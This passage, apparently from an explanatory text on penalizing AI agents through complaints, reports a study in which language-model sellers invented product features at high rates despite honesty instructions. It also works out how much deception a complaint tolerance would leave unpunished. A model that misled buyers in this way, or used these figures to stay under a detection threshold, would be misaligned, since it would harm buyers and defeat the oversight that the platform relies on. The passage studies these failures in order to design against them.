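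Some residents will report too little, because complaining takes time or they do not know whom to blame. Suppose people on the main road report all the harm they suffer and people on the side street report less than half. The charge for the side street is then less than 3, so even with the extra driving cost of 1 it is cheaper than the main road. An agent that learns from such charges will choose the side street because its residents complain less.

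*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a penalty based on complaints in a simulated market where language models sold products. When the models had to compete, they invented product features at rates of 63% to 80%, even when instructed to be honest. The platform could not check their claims and saw only complaints, some of which satisfied buyers made by mistake. Buyers take part in the sale, so they are not third parties, but complaints from residents would raise the same difficulty.

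A penalty proportional to complaints would punish honest sellers for those mistakes. Yang and colleagues therefore ignore complaints up to a tolerance, set at about 7.5%. Above it, the fall in a seller's rating is:

fall in rating = c × (1 + 3.6 × rating) × (complaint rate − tolerance)

Here c sets the strength of the penalty, and the rating runs from 0 to 1. The penalty for a given excess is 4.6 times as large for a top-rated seller as for one with a rating of zero. The model assumes that buyers trust highly rated sellers and so complain less often when those sellers mislead them, and the larger penalty compensates for this.

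The higher penalty does not apply below the tolerance, so a seller can mislead some buyers without being penalized. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and half the buyers misled by a seller with a rating of zero complain. That seller can mislead about 6% of its buyers before complaints reach 7.5%. Under the model's assumption, only about 11% of buyers misled by a top-rated seller complain, so that seller can mislead about 42%. Yang and colleagues report that their scheme is robust to gaming of the tolerance, but these figures show how much deception could go unpunished if detection were this weak. A lower tolerance would catch more of this deception but harm more honest sellers.

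The models also needed help to respond to the penalty. After a seller's rating fell, Yang and colleagues added a short note to its prompt, reminding it to watch its rating and sales and to reconsider its behavior. With this note, all the models they tested invented far fewer features when lying reduced their sales than when it carried no penalty. A similar reminder given at the same times, but without the note's content, did not account for the effect. Simply stating the rating rule in the prompt did not produce the same self-correcting reasoning. A designer who charges language-model agents for harm may therefore need to make sure the agents connect the charge with their actions.
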